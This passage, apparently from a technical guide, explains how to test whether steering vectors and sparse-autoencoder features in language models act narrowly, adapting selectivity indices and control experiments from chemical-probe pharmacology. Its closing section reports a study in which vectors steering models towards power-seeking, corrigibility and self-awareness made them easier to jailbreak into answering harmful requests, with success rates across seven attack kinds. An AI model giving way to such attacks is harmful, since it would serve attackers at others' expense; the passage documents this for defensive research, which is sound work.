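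One remedy, which Ong and colleagues use in their matrix, is to set every statistically insignificant change to zero. This removes most of the spurious readings but also deletes real effects near the detection limit. If five of component A's ten weak effects disappeared, its entropy would fall from 1.84 to 1.17, and if all ten did, to 0. In a study with few prompts, keeping every reading will therefore make components look broader than they are, while keeping only the significant ones will make them look narrower.

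Calculating the index both ways gives a useful range. A tester can also simulate a perfectly selective component by keeping the measured on-target effect and replacing every off-target effect with random noise of the measured size. The measured entropy is evidence of breadth only if it is above the range of entropies from these simulations.

### What doesn't carry over from drugs

All these indices were designed for binding, which has no negative values, so applying them to behaviour means discarding the signs of the effects. This can hide information, as Yap's five steering vectors show. The table gives each vector's effect at strength 2 in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), omitting the deference score because it mirrors the autonomy score by definition. The last two columns give Yap's ratio of the on-target effect to the strongest off-target effect, and the entropy calculated from the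 four scores shown.

| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking | Ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 | +0.37 | +0.94 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.08 | +0.45 | 0.91 | 1.22 |
| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 | +0.19 | +0.65 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 | −0.52 | +0.47 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| Risk calibration | +1.29 | +0.26 | −0.49 | +0.40 | 0.31 | 1.19 |

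The persistence vector made the agent less persistent, and the deference vector made it more autonomous, which means less deferential. Both still count as having an on-target effect of 0.52 when the signs are dropped, so a tester should check the direction of the on-target effect before calculating any index.

The table also shows why an index of breadth can't support a label. By entropy, the risk calibration vector is the most selective of the five, but its effects are concentrated on autonomy, which it changed three times as much as risk-taking. Yap's ratio, which depends on the label, ranks that vector last and the autonomy vector first, while entropy ranks them the other way round. With 50 scenarios per condition, the differences in entropy are small enough to be noise, but an index that measured fidelity to the label should have shown a clear difference in the opposite direction.

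Drug indices have this limitation too. PI-103 has the lowest entropy of the 38 inhibitors, but it is known for inhibiting PI3-kinase, which wasn't on the panel. ERK5-IN-1 is among the most selective compounds in the experiments of Reinecke and colleagues, yet they note that its effects in cells come mainly from inhibiting BRD4, a protein their method can't detect.

A partition index of 0.5 for a steering vector is just a ratio of scores, because effects on behaviour don't compete as kinases do for drug molecules. Its value depends on the units. If a vector changes concision by 1.0 point and apparent expertise by 0.5, concision's share is 0.67. But if other vectors typically change concision by 1.0 and expertise by 0.25, dividing by these typical changes gives effects of 1 and 2, and concision's share falls to 0.33. Both raw and scaled scores are defensible, so a report has to state which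 it uses.

For the same reason, the drug benchmarks don't apply. Uitdehaag and Zaman suggest calling a kinase inhibitor selective if its entropy is below about 2, because the average for their 38 drugs was 1.8. No such average exists for steering vectors, and any average would differ between panels.

Correlated behaviours inflate every index that counts or adds up effects. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector that Ong and colleagues built for explaining policies clearly raised initiative (by 1.09 points) and step-by-step teaching (by 0.92), and lowered punchiness (by 0.89). All three behaviours belong to the main axis from elaboration to terseness. If these were the only effects, the entropy would be 1.09, equivalent to about three behaviours, although arguably only one trait changed. Since steering in these models produces only about five kinds of variation, an equivalent number of 20 behaviours can't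 mean 20 independent side effects. It helps to merge near-duplicate behaviours before calculating the index, and to calculate it again after subtracting the main axis.

Finally, an inert component can score well or badly depending on the index. If a component has no effect on a panel of 67 behaviours and every reading is noise, *S* with a suitable threshold is 0, which looks perfectly selective. The entropy of the raw readings is about 3.9, close to its maximum of 4.2. If a tester sets the insignificant readings to zero, the total is zero and the shares are undefined. None of these results measures selectivity, so it makes sense to calculate an index only for components with a clear on-target effect.

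### Four numbers in place of one

Bosc and colleagues found no single index that was definitively better than the rest. They suggest pairing uncorrelated indices, such as a window or ranking score with the entropy or partition index. For network components, the following four numbers cover more of what a user needs to know and are easier to interpret than any index based on shares.

1. **The on-target effect**, with its sign, its confidence interval and its rank among all the effects on the panel. This identifies inert components, reversed effects and misleading labels.

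2. **The margin**, which is the on-target effect divided by the strongest off-target effect, along with the name of the behaviour that has the strongest off-target effect. To avoid flattering a component, calculate it a second time with the lower limit of the on-target interval and the highest upper limit among the off-target intervals.

3. **The number of behaviours that change by more than a preset amount**, separately for near relatives, harms and the random sample. This is *S* without the division, so readers can see the size of the panel. It should come with the number of behaviours for which the result is undecided.

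4. **The lowest ratio of an off-target EC50 to the on-target EC50.** The other three numbers describe one steering strength, and this one shows how much room there is before the first side effect catches up.

The summary for the concision vector in earlier examples, tested at strength 4, might be as follows. The vector's largest effect is to make answers more concise, by 1.0 point (90 per cent interval 0.93 to 1.07). Its strongest side effect is to reduce apparent expertise by 0.25 points, which gives a margin of 4, or 2.9 with the cautious limits. It changes four of ten near relatives, none of ten harms and one of 40 sampled behaviours by more than 0.1, and two near relatives are undecided. The lowest EC50 ratio is 4, for apparent expertise.

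Ranking thousands of SAE features is one task that sometimes requires a single number. For features intended for steering, the cautious version of the margin is a reasonable choice, provided that the ranking excludes features with a weak or reversed on-target effect. For studying whether features stand for single concepts, the entropy is more relevant, as long as the panel has few near-duplicates and the report gives the noise baseline next to the score. In either case, the tester should choose the index before seeing the results, because with ten to choose from, almost any component can score better than the others on one of them.

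## Testing whether the named component causes the effect

A profile doesn't establish that a component changed the behaviours for the reason suggested by its label. Adding a concision vector, for example, might shorten answers because adding any vector of that size shortens them, or because the examples used to build it had something in common besides concision. Biologists have the same problem when they use a drug to find out what a protein does, and they have developed controls for it.

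### What biologists require of a chemical probe

A chemical probe is a small molecule that researchers use to learn a protein's function by blocking or activating it. A probe that acts on several proteins gives misleading results, although a medicine can work that way. Arrowsmith and colleagues (2015), in *The promise and peril of chemical probes*, describe the six criteria in the table. The first five are minimum requirements set by the Structural Genomics Consortium, a collaboration of academic and industrial chemists, for probes of proteins that regulate genes. Arrowsmith and colleagues recommend the sixth themselves, though they accept that two excellent probes for a protein, each with an inactive analogue, are often unrealistic and not always necessary.

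| Criterion | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | Below 100 nM on the isolated protein | Allows a low dose |
| Selectivity within the family | More than 30-fold over related proteins | Excludes near relatives |
| Wider profiling | A standard off-target panel and other large protein families | Finds unrelated off-targets |
| Activity in cells | An on-target effect below 1 micromolar | Shows that the probe reaches the protein |
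| Inactive analogue | A close chemical relative that doesn't act on the target | Reveals effects that don't need the target |
| Second probe | Same target, completely different structure | Makes shared off-targets unlikely |

Arrowsmith and colleagues note that other kinds of protein may need other thresholds, but *The era of high-quality chemical probes* gives the same figures for potency and selectivity as consensus criteria. Few kinase inhibitors meet these criteria. When Mills and colleagues applied a similar definition (a Kd below 100 nM and a CATDS above 0.5), only 16 of their 192 compounds qualified.

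The last two criteria test a causal claim. For example, the probe UNC1999 inhibits EZH2, an enzyme that silences genes. UNC2400, a close analogue made by methylating UNC1999, is over 1,000 times less potent. If both molecules slow cell growth equally, the loss of EZH2 activity is probably not the reason.

Without such controls, a wrong label can last for years. Suppliers sell dorsomorphin as an inhibitor of the kinase AMPK and of TGF-β receptor kinases, but it inhibits at least ten other kinases more potently than either. Iniparib reached the last stage of clinical trials as an inhibitor of the DNA-repair enzyme PARP. It failed there, and researchers showed only afterward that it reacts indiscriminately with many proteins.

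Researchers often misuse even good probes. In *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes*, Sterling, Baker and colleagues (2023) reviewed 662 papers that used one of eight recommended probes on cells. Only 4 per cent kept to the recommended concentrations and included both an inactive analogue and a second probe. The table shows four of the five probes that have an inactive analogue.

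| Probe | Papers | Kept to the recommended dose | Used the inactive analogue | Used a second inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC1999 | 49 | 37% | 12% | 47% |
| UNC0638 | 54 | 17% | 2% | 43% |
| GSK-J4 | 153 | 81% | 11% | None available |
| A-485 | 30 | 27% | 10% | 40% |

The dose figures depend on which recommended limit is used. For UNC1999, one website advises at most 3 micromolar and another at most 0.4 micromolar, and under the stricter limit compliance falls from 37 to 10 per cent. Sterling and colleagues also chose probes with few enough papers to read by hand, so the 4 per cent may not hold for all probes. It is harder to excuse the failure to use inactive analogues, because each of these four probes has one.

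Sterling and colleagues propose a "rule of two" as a minimum. Every study should use either two different probes for the same target or one probe with its inactive analogue, at recommended concentrations. A shortage of inactive analogues limits the second option. *The Chemical Probes Portal* (Sanfelice, Antolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public catalogue that lists 803 probes but has suitable inactive analogues for only 332 compounds.

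### Drugs that worked without their targets

A more direct test is to give the drug to cells that lack the supposed target. If the drug works only through that protein, it should not affect them. Blagg and Workman (2017), in *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology*, recommend this test. Their gold standard is instead to give the target a mutation that stops the drug from binding, then check that the drug's effect disappears.

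Lin, Giuliano and colleagues used gene editing to remove the kinase MELK from cancer cells (*CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, 2017). Earlier experiments had suggested that the cells needed MELK to multiply, and a MELK inhibitor called OTS167 was already in clinical trials. The edited cells multiplied at the normal rate, and OTS167 still stopped them from multiplying.

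The same laboratory then tested ten drugs aimed at six proteins. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) report in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* that every drug worked just as well in cells that lacked its supposed target. Cancer cells supposedly need five of the proteins, according to the review *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* The sixth was caspase-3, which helps cells to self-destruct. The drug PAC-1 was meant to activate caspase-3, but it killed cells that had none.

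These experiments used long-established cell lines, which may not reflect how cancers behave in the body, as the researchers acknowledged to The Hospitalist. Ten drugs are also too few to show how common the problem is. But the result is strong evidence against the accepted explanation for these ten, at least in the cells tested.

A failed test can also lead to a better label. One of the ten, OTS964, was meant to inhibit the kinase PBK, but a genetic search for its real target led to another kinase, CDK11. The Chemical Probes Portal's *OTS964* page now lists it as a CDK11 inhibitor, and one expert reviewer there thinks it may be suitable as a selective one.

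Saracatinib, an inhibitor of the kinase Src, passes the test for one effect and fails it for another. *Inhibition of Src signaling induces autophagic killing of Toxoplasma gondii* reports that the drug helps cells kill the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, but not if the cells lack Src, which supports the Src explanation. However, *Nuclear expression of Lyn, a Src family kinase member* reports that after Src was reduced by about 85 per cent in kidney cancer cells, saracatinib still triggered cell death and slowed the cells' movement in one of the cell lines.

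The kidney result is less conclusive than one from complete removal of Src would be, because the remaining 15 per cent might be enough for the drug to act on. Saracatinib may also have worked through one of Src's close relatives, which it inhibits too, or through a more distant protein. *Src inhibitors act through different mechanisms in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer models* found that saracatinib directly inhibits EGFR, a growth-factor receptor outside the Src family.

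A causal claim needs a separate test for each effect and setting. A concision vector might shorten answers by activating a concision feature but make them sound less expert through some other mechanism.

### Four controls for a network component

The drug controls suggest four procedures for networks. Researchers already use some of them separately. The combination and the details below are a proposal.

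| Control | Supports the label | Undermines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with matched random directions | Almost none changes the target behaviour as much | Many change it as much |
| Steer with randomly chosen SAE features | Unrelated features rarely have the effect | Unrelated features often have it |
| Steer with a second vector for the same concept, built from different data | It has the same on-target effect and a similar profile | It lacks the effect, or its profile is very different |
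| Ablate the named feature, then steer again | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect remains |

**Random directions.** The tester adds each matched random control at the same layer and strength as the component. If *r* of *k* random directions change the target behaviour at least as much as the component does, the *p*-value is

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*k* + 1).

If none of 19 random directions matches the component's effect, *p* is 0.05. Reaching 0.01 requires 99 random directions, again with no match. Based on Ong and colleagues' compute figures, running the whole panel on 19 random directions at a single strength would take about 11 GPU-hours.

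This test is easy to pass, since random directions barely changed any score when Ong and colleagues tried them. A harder test uses the steering vector's own data. The experimenter takes the pairs of responses that produced the concision vector, swaps the concise and long responses in a random half of them, averages the differences again and rescales the result to the original length. The swaps cancel what the pairs have in common, including concision, but leave differences in topic and wording. The scrambled vector is therefore the closest equivalent to an inactive analogue. If it also shortens answers, the original vector's effect may have little to do with concision.

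**Random SAE features** are also a harder test than random directions, because they lie where the model's activations vary. They should come from the same SAE and be active about as often as the named feature. Suppose 30 of 100 such features shorten answers at least as much as the concision feature. Then *p* is 31/101, or 0.31, and the concision feature's effect is not unusual. A few of the 30 might themselves concern brevity, so the tester needs to set a rule for excluding related features before steering with any of the random ones.

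The second vector should be built from data that differ from the first set in topic, format and author. If every concise example in both data sets is also blunt, both vectors will encode bluntness too, and their agreement will be weak evidence that conciseness causes the effect. Using a different method to build the second vector also helps, since Siu and colleagues found that methods with the same aim can have different side effects. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are nearly identical, so the second adds little independent evidence.

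The tester should adjust the strengths of the two vectors until they make answers equally concise, then compare their side effects. If both make answers sound less expert, that effect probably accompanies concision in this model. If only the first makes answers less polite, that effect is specific to the first vector, and a better vector might avoid it.

**Ablating and steering again.** This experiment tests whether a vector works through a particular feature, for example whether it shortens answers by activating the concision feature. It is the counterpart of giving a drug to cells that lack its target. The simplest version holds the feature at zero while steering with the vector. But that also removes the feature's normal effects, which may change the answers by itself.

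A better version is to freeze the feature. At each token, the tester runs the model on the same text without steering, reads the feature's value and holds the feature there in the steered run. The feature then keeps its usual activity but can't respond to the vector, much like a protein with a mutation that only stops the drug from binding. The share of the effect that depends on the feature is

share = 1 − (effect with the feature frozen / effect without freezing).

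If the vector normally makes answers more concise by 1.0 point, but by only 0.3 with the feature frozen, then 70 per cent of the effect depends on that feature. If freezing the feature only reduces the effect to 0.95, the share is 5 per cent and the explanation is wrong or badly incomplete. Freezing randomly chosen features shows how much the effect would drop regardless of which feature was frozen.

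For this control, the frozen feature has to be separate from the one used for steering. It should be the component named in the label as the route for the effect, such as a feature in a later layer. If the tester freezes the steering feature at the layer where they add it, the freeze cancels the addition, so the effect disappears whatever the feature represents.

### When other parts of the network take over

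A model can often perform a task without a component it normally uses. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, copy the right name to the output. Disabling all of these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

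*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so compensation does not require dropout. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. They found that compensation was common but usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot.

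Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup component. Removing a head's output can reduce the norm of the activations, and the normalisation then scales up what remains.

Self-repair can make an important component look minor. If a head contributes 4 points to the score of the right answer, and removing it makes other heads contribute 3 points more, the score falls by only 1. The persistence of a behaviour after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated component played no part in it.

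Steering after ablation is less vulnerable to this problem, as the MELK experiment illustrates. OTS167 still stopped the growth of cells edited to remove MELK, even though a drug that acts only on MELK would have had nothing to act on. Adaptation to losing MELK might explain why the edited cells kept multiplying, but it wouldn't explain why the drug still stopped them.

Compensation could still affect a steering test, because later components might respond differently to the rest of the vector when the concision feature is frozen. To check, the tester can compare the activity of later components in two steered runs, one with the feature frozen and one without. If some become more active only when the feature is frozen, the tester can hold those at their values from the unfrozen run and measure the effect again. If the effect disappears, the vector normally works through the named feature.

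A concept may also be split across several SAE features, in which case freezing one blocks only part of the route. Freezing the related features together would show this, as long as freezing random groups of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen when researchers copy the activation along one direction from one prompt to another. A toy network like theirs computes three activations from an input *x*:

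*a*₁ = *x*, *a*₂ = 0, *a*₃ = *x*,

output = 2*a*₂ + *a*₃.

The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through *a*₃. The first activation tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Now we copy the activation along the direction halfway between *a*₁ and *a*₂ from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. This adds half of the difference of 4 in *a*₁ to each activation, so *a*₁ becomes 3 and *a*₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The output normally depends only on *a*₃, even though this result makes it look as though the network stores its input along the copied direction and reads it from there.

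Makelov and colleagues interpreted some results from real language models this way, in the name-completion task and in factual recall. To detect such illusions, they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. In the toy network this leaves only *a*₂, which is zero in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the original result counts as an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also argued that the cases found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

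The objection weakens the test as a general way of rejecting explanations, but the toy network still shows that an intervention can succeed without revealing how a model normally works. An intervention that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use is acceptable to someone who only wants shorter answers, provided the panel shows few side effects, but it doesn't support the claim that the model represents concision along this direction.

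Makelov and colleagues' test also doesn't work when someone simply adds a steering vector. In the toy network, adding 2 to both *a*₁ and *a*₂ raises the output by 4, and so does adding 2 to *a*₂ alone. Removing the ineffective part of the vector doesn't change its effect on the output, so the vector would always pass.

For added vectors, it is more informative to check whether the effective part of the vector varies in ordinary use. The tester estimates that part from gradients, then records the model's activations along it for concise and long answers written without steering. If the activations differ between the two kinds of answer, and steering keeps them roughly within their usual range, the vector probably acts through a route the model normally uses. If the usual values run from −2 to 3 and steering raises them to 20, the result shows what the vector can do to the model but little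 about what the model does without it. In the toy network, *a*₂ never varies. The check is only approximate in a real model, because gradients describe small changes and steering often makes large ones.

### When the score hides the effect

All of these controls depend on the behaviour's score, which can improve for the wrong reason. Raedler and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered pretrained and fine-tuned language models to reduce social bias. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate bias measures did not show the difference.

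Suppose, for example, that each question on a test has three answers to choose from: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that has nothing to do with the question. The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers divided by the total number of stereotyped and contradicting answers, so 50 per cent means no bias.

| | Stereotyped | Contradicting | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
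| No steering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Vector A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Vector B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Both vectors seem to remove the bias completely. Vector A does so partly by making stereotyped answers less common. Vector B leaves them exactly as common as before and replaces the unrelated answers with ones that contradict the stereotype.

Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations along fewer directions, so pushing them away from stereotypes also affects unrelated behaviour. Whether or not this explanation is right, a vector tested on a pretrained model needs testing again on the fine-tuned version that people will use.

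Vector B could also pass the controls, because random directions would rarely improve the bias score as much and a second vector might improve it in the same misleading way. The tester should therefore count each kind of answer separately and apply the controls to the number of stereotyped answers, which vector B hasn't changed.

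## Judging a claim that a component is monosemantic or narrowly targeted

A component can pass every control and still be given a label that goes beyond the evidence. Papers often cite evidence for a weaker claim in support of a stronger one, so it helps to write out the full claim before judging it.

### Five claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Responds mostly to X | Most of the component's total activation falls on X, in more than one dataset |
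| Responds only to X | A large sample from the whole range of activation, including weak values, contains almost nothing but X |
| Changes X | Altering the component changes X by more than matched controls do |
| Changes X and little else on this panel | The other behaviours on a named panel stay within a margin set beforehand, with few exceptions |
| Changes only X | No finite test is enough |

The claims in the table get stronger from top to bottom, but evidence about what a component responds to doesn't count towards a claim about its effects. Arad and colleagues found a gap between their input scores, which measure response, and their output scores, which measure effect.

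Even an approximate version of a claim containing "only" takes many samples to support. If a tester samples 299 activations at random and all of them fall on X, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 1 per cent of activations fall on something else. Showing with the same confidence that at most 1 per cent of behaviours change would also take a random sample of 299 behaviours, none of which changed.

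The sample also has to include inputs that activate the component. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing neither. In such a sample, the label "Socrates" would predict every token correctly, as would any other label for something rare.

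### The early specificity tests

Researchers hoped that SAE features might be monosemantic after finding that many neurons were not. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on that kind of model, a one-layer transformer, and examined a few features closely. For a feature that seemed to represent Arabic script, they checked what share of its activations were on Arabic text at each strength. Strong activations were almost all on Arabic text, and weak ones were more mixed. They also checked how much Arabic text the feature missed and whether it made Arabic tokens more likely in the output.

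In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They used a language model to grade how well passages that activated a feature to different degrees matched the feature's label. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. Anthropic briefly released a version of the model with this feature amplified, and it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

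The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to the post, the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active, because weak activations far outnumber strong ones. One commenter added that if a feature combined the bridge with positive sentiment, a strong activation might clearly mean the bridge, while a weak one could mean either. Another suggestion in the comments was to ignore activations below about half of the maximum.

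Ignoring weak activations is reasonable for a monitor, which needs a threshold anyway, provided the label states the threshold. It is less convincing as an account of the model, because later layers receive the weak activations too. These tests therefore support the claim that a feature "responds mostly to X" for strong activations. Amplifying the bridge feature clearly shows that it "changes X", but the fact that the model then mentions a bridge in every conversation is not evidence that the feature changes "little else".

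### Efficacy and selectivity reported separately

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, came closer to testing "little else". They trained SAEs on two language models and found features for grammatical concepts, such as plural number, that work across many languages. They studied 15 languages that have grammatical gender, and one feature was among the most influential for gender in all of them.

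They then had a model translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest normal value. They compared each translation with the unsteered version, using probes trained to read grammar from the model's activations. Efficacy is the share of translations in which the intended concept flipped, for instance from present to past tense. Selectivity is the share in which no other concept's probe output changed. Steering one feature often flipped the intended concept, although it often failed for some concepts, and other concepts rarely changed.

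Reporting the two numbers separately is good practice, but this definition of selectivity counts failed interventions as selective. Suppose steering flips the tense in 16 of 64 translations, also changes the gender in eight of those 16, and leaves the other 48 unchanged. Selectivity is 56/64, or 88 per cent, even though half of the successful interventions had a side effect. A feature that does nothing scores 100 per cent. Also calculating selectivity for the successful interventions alone would fix this.

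The panel was also small. It covered only grammar, so an intervention that made a translation ruder as well as putting it in the past tense would count as selective. Each setting had 64 examples, so even a perfect score would not rule out interference in up to 4.6 per cent of cases. Brinkmann and colleagues chose the intervention strength that worked best for each concept and language, and some outputs still degenerated.

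Some overlap between concepts probably comes from language itself. On average, two grammatical values shared 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 per cent. The French pronoun "il", for example, is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. The experiment supports the claim that these features change one grammatical concept and few other grammatical concepts, but it doesn't show that they are selective in general.

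### What SAEBench can support

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a set of eight measures and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Four of the measures test targeted change:

- **RAVEL** changes one fact and checks the others. The model should come to believe that Paris is in Japan but still that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
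- **Unlearning** pushes features tied to hazardous biology to negative values, then checks that the model does worse on questions about that subject and no worse on others.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much the bias falls.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the features most associated with one class, such as one profession, and checks whether the probe for that class suffers more than the probes for others.

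The last two measures don't run the rest of the model. They test whether removing features changes what a classifier can detect in the activations, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's behaviour. All four measures rate a whole SAE, so you can't infer much about a particular feature from a high score.

Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). In one check, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The table shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run of each to distinguish them.

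| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, success in changing the fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL's combined score is the average of its success score and an isolation score for the facts that should stay the same. The combined score hardly varied between seeds while the success score varied a lot, so the isolation score must have moved in the opposite direction by nearly the same amount. The two separate scores are more useful than the average for judging a claim about selectivity, because an intervention that changes nothing and one that changes every fact would both average about 0.5.

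Chanin also tested whether better SAEs get better scores. This requires knowing the true features, so the test used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from known features. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with ten features had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 50 or more features, scores on that test fell as SAEs were trained longer on a real language model. Chanin advises against using either test, and on this evidence published claims of selectivity that rest on them need new support.

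RAVEL could not be tested this way because the artificial data contain no facts about cities. RAVEL's low noise makes it the most promising of the four tests, but nobody has shown that its scores reflect the ground truth. Chanin also cites earlier work in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated labelling, probing and causal editing. A monosemanticity score therefore means little without a random baseline's score for comparison.

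### One concept, at which dictionary size?

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE, called its dictionary size. A larger dictionary often splits a feature into narrower ones. In one case, a feature for base64-encoded text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Both the broad feature and the narrower ones can look monosemantic, so what counts as one concept depends on the dictionary size.

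A larger SAE can learn combinations of features that a smaller one represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with room for nine can learn one feature for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, which favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information. The "blue square" feature would pass a test for responding to one thing, but steering with it would change both colour and shape.

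To see whether this happens in real models, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It approximated 49,152 features from GPT-2 small as combinations of 2,304 simpler parts, about four per feature. The parts of an Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people, astronomy and German. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions, so this breakdown misses something in many features.

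Small dictionaries have the opposite fault of leaving concepts out. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, and one of those 657 was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Even with the size fixed, only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random seed, according to work that Chanin cites.

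Absorption is a less visible problem. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate one fewer feature on pigs by having the pig feature also represent "mammal" and leaving the mammal feature inactive. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95 per cent of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. A precision score won't reveal the missed words, because the feature can still respond only to words that start with S. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so choosing a larger dictionary to get narrower features can make absorption worse.

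Features can also divide one effect between them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this sharding and gives an example from the small model Pythia-160M, where one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet adding either one raised the score of the word "aim" by about the same amount (0.56 and 0.61), and their effects across the test prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The labels "definite article" and "possessive" accurately describe what activates these features but would be misleading as descriptions of what they do.

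When a concept's effect is spread over several features, each may look weak on its own. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested this by adding similar, lower-ranked features to steering vectors built from SAE features. In Llama-2-7B, with one common selection method, this raised the success rate for making text less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B it had no effect (73.77 against 73.79). A tester who finds a weak on-target effect should therefore try adding similar features before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

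A claim about an SAE feature needs to name the SAE, and it helps to check whether the feature splits in a larger dictionary and recurs in a retrained one. If the feature neither splits nor recurs, the claim may still be true of that feature, but it is weak evidence about how the model itself separates concepts.

### Whether a side effect belongs to the concept

Suppose a vector for concision also makes answers sound less expert. The model may be unable to write concisely and sound expert at the same time, or this vector may happen to contain something extra. If someone can remove the side effect and keep the main effect even once, then concision doesn't require the side effect, at least for that model and those tests. Failing to remove it is much weaker evidence that concision does require it, since a better search might succeed.

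Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, ran this test on a serious side effect. They built vectors for three traits: corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. All three made the models easier to jailbreak, meaning that attackers could more often trick them into answering harmful requests. Li and Kasneci then searched for a single direction *r*, of length 1, to remove from each steering vector *v*:

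*v*\* = *v* − (*r* · *v*) *r*.

They trained *r* to restore refusals of harmful requests under two constraints. The model's output on prompts about the trait had to stay close to its output with the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests could not increase. The table gives the average success rate across seven kinds of attack.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
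| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Share of intended effect kept | 104.9% | 87.6% | 112.6% |

The last row shows results for the vectors with the learned direction removed. Removing it eliminated most of the added vulnerability, including to three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search, and preserved most or all of the intended effect. The vulnerability was therefore not inherent in the traits. The intended effect fell most for Qwen2.5-14B steered towards the traits, which kept about 75 per cent of it.

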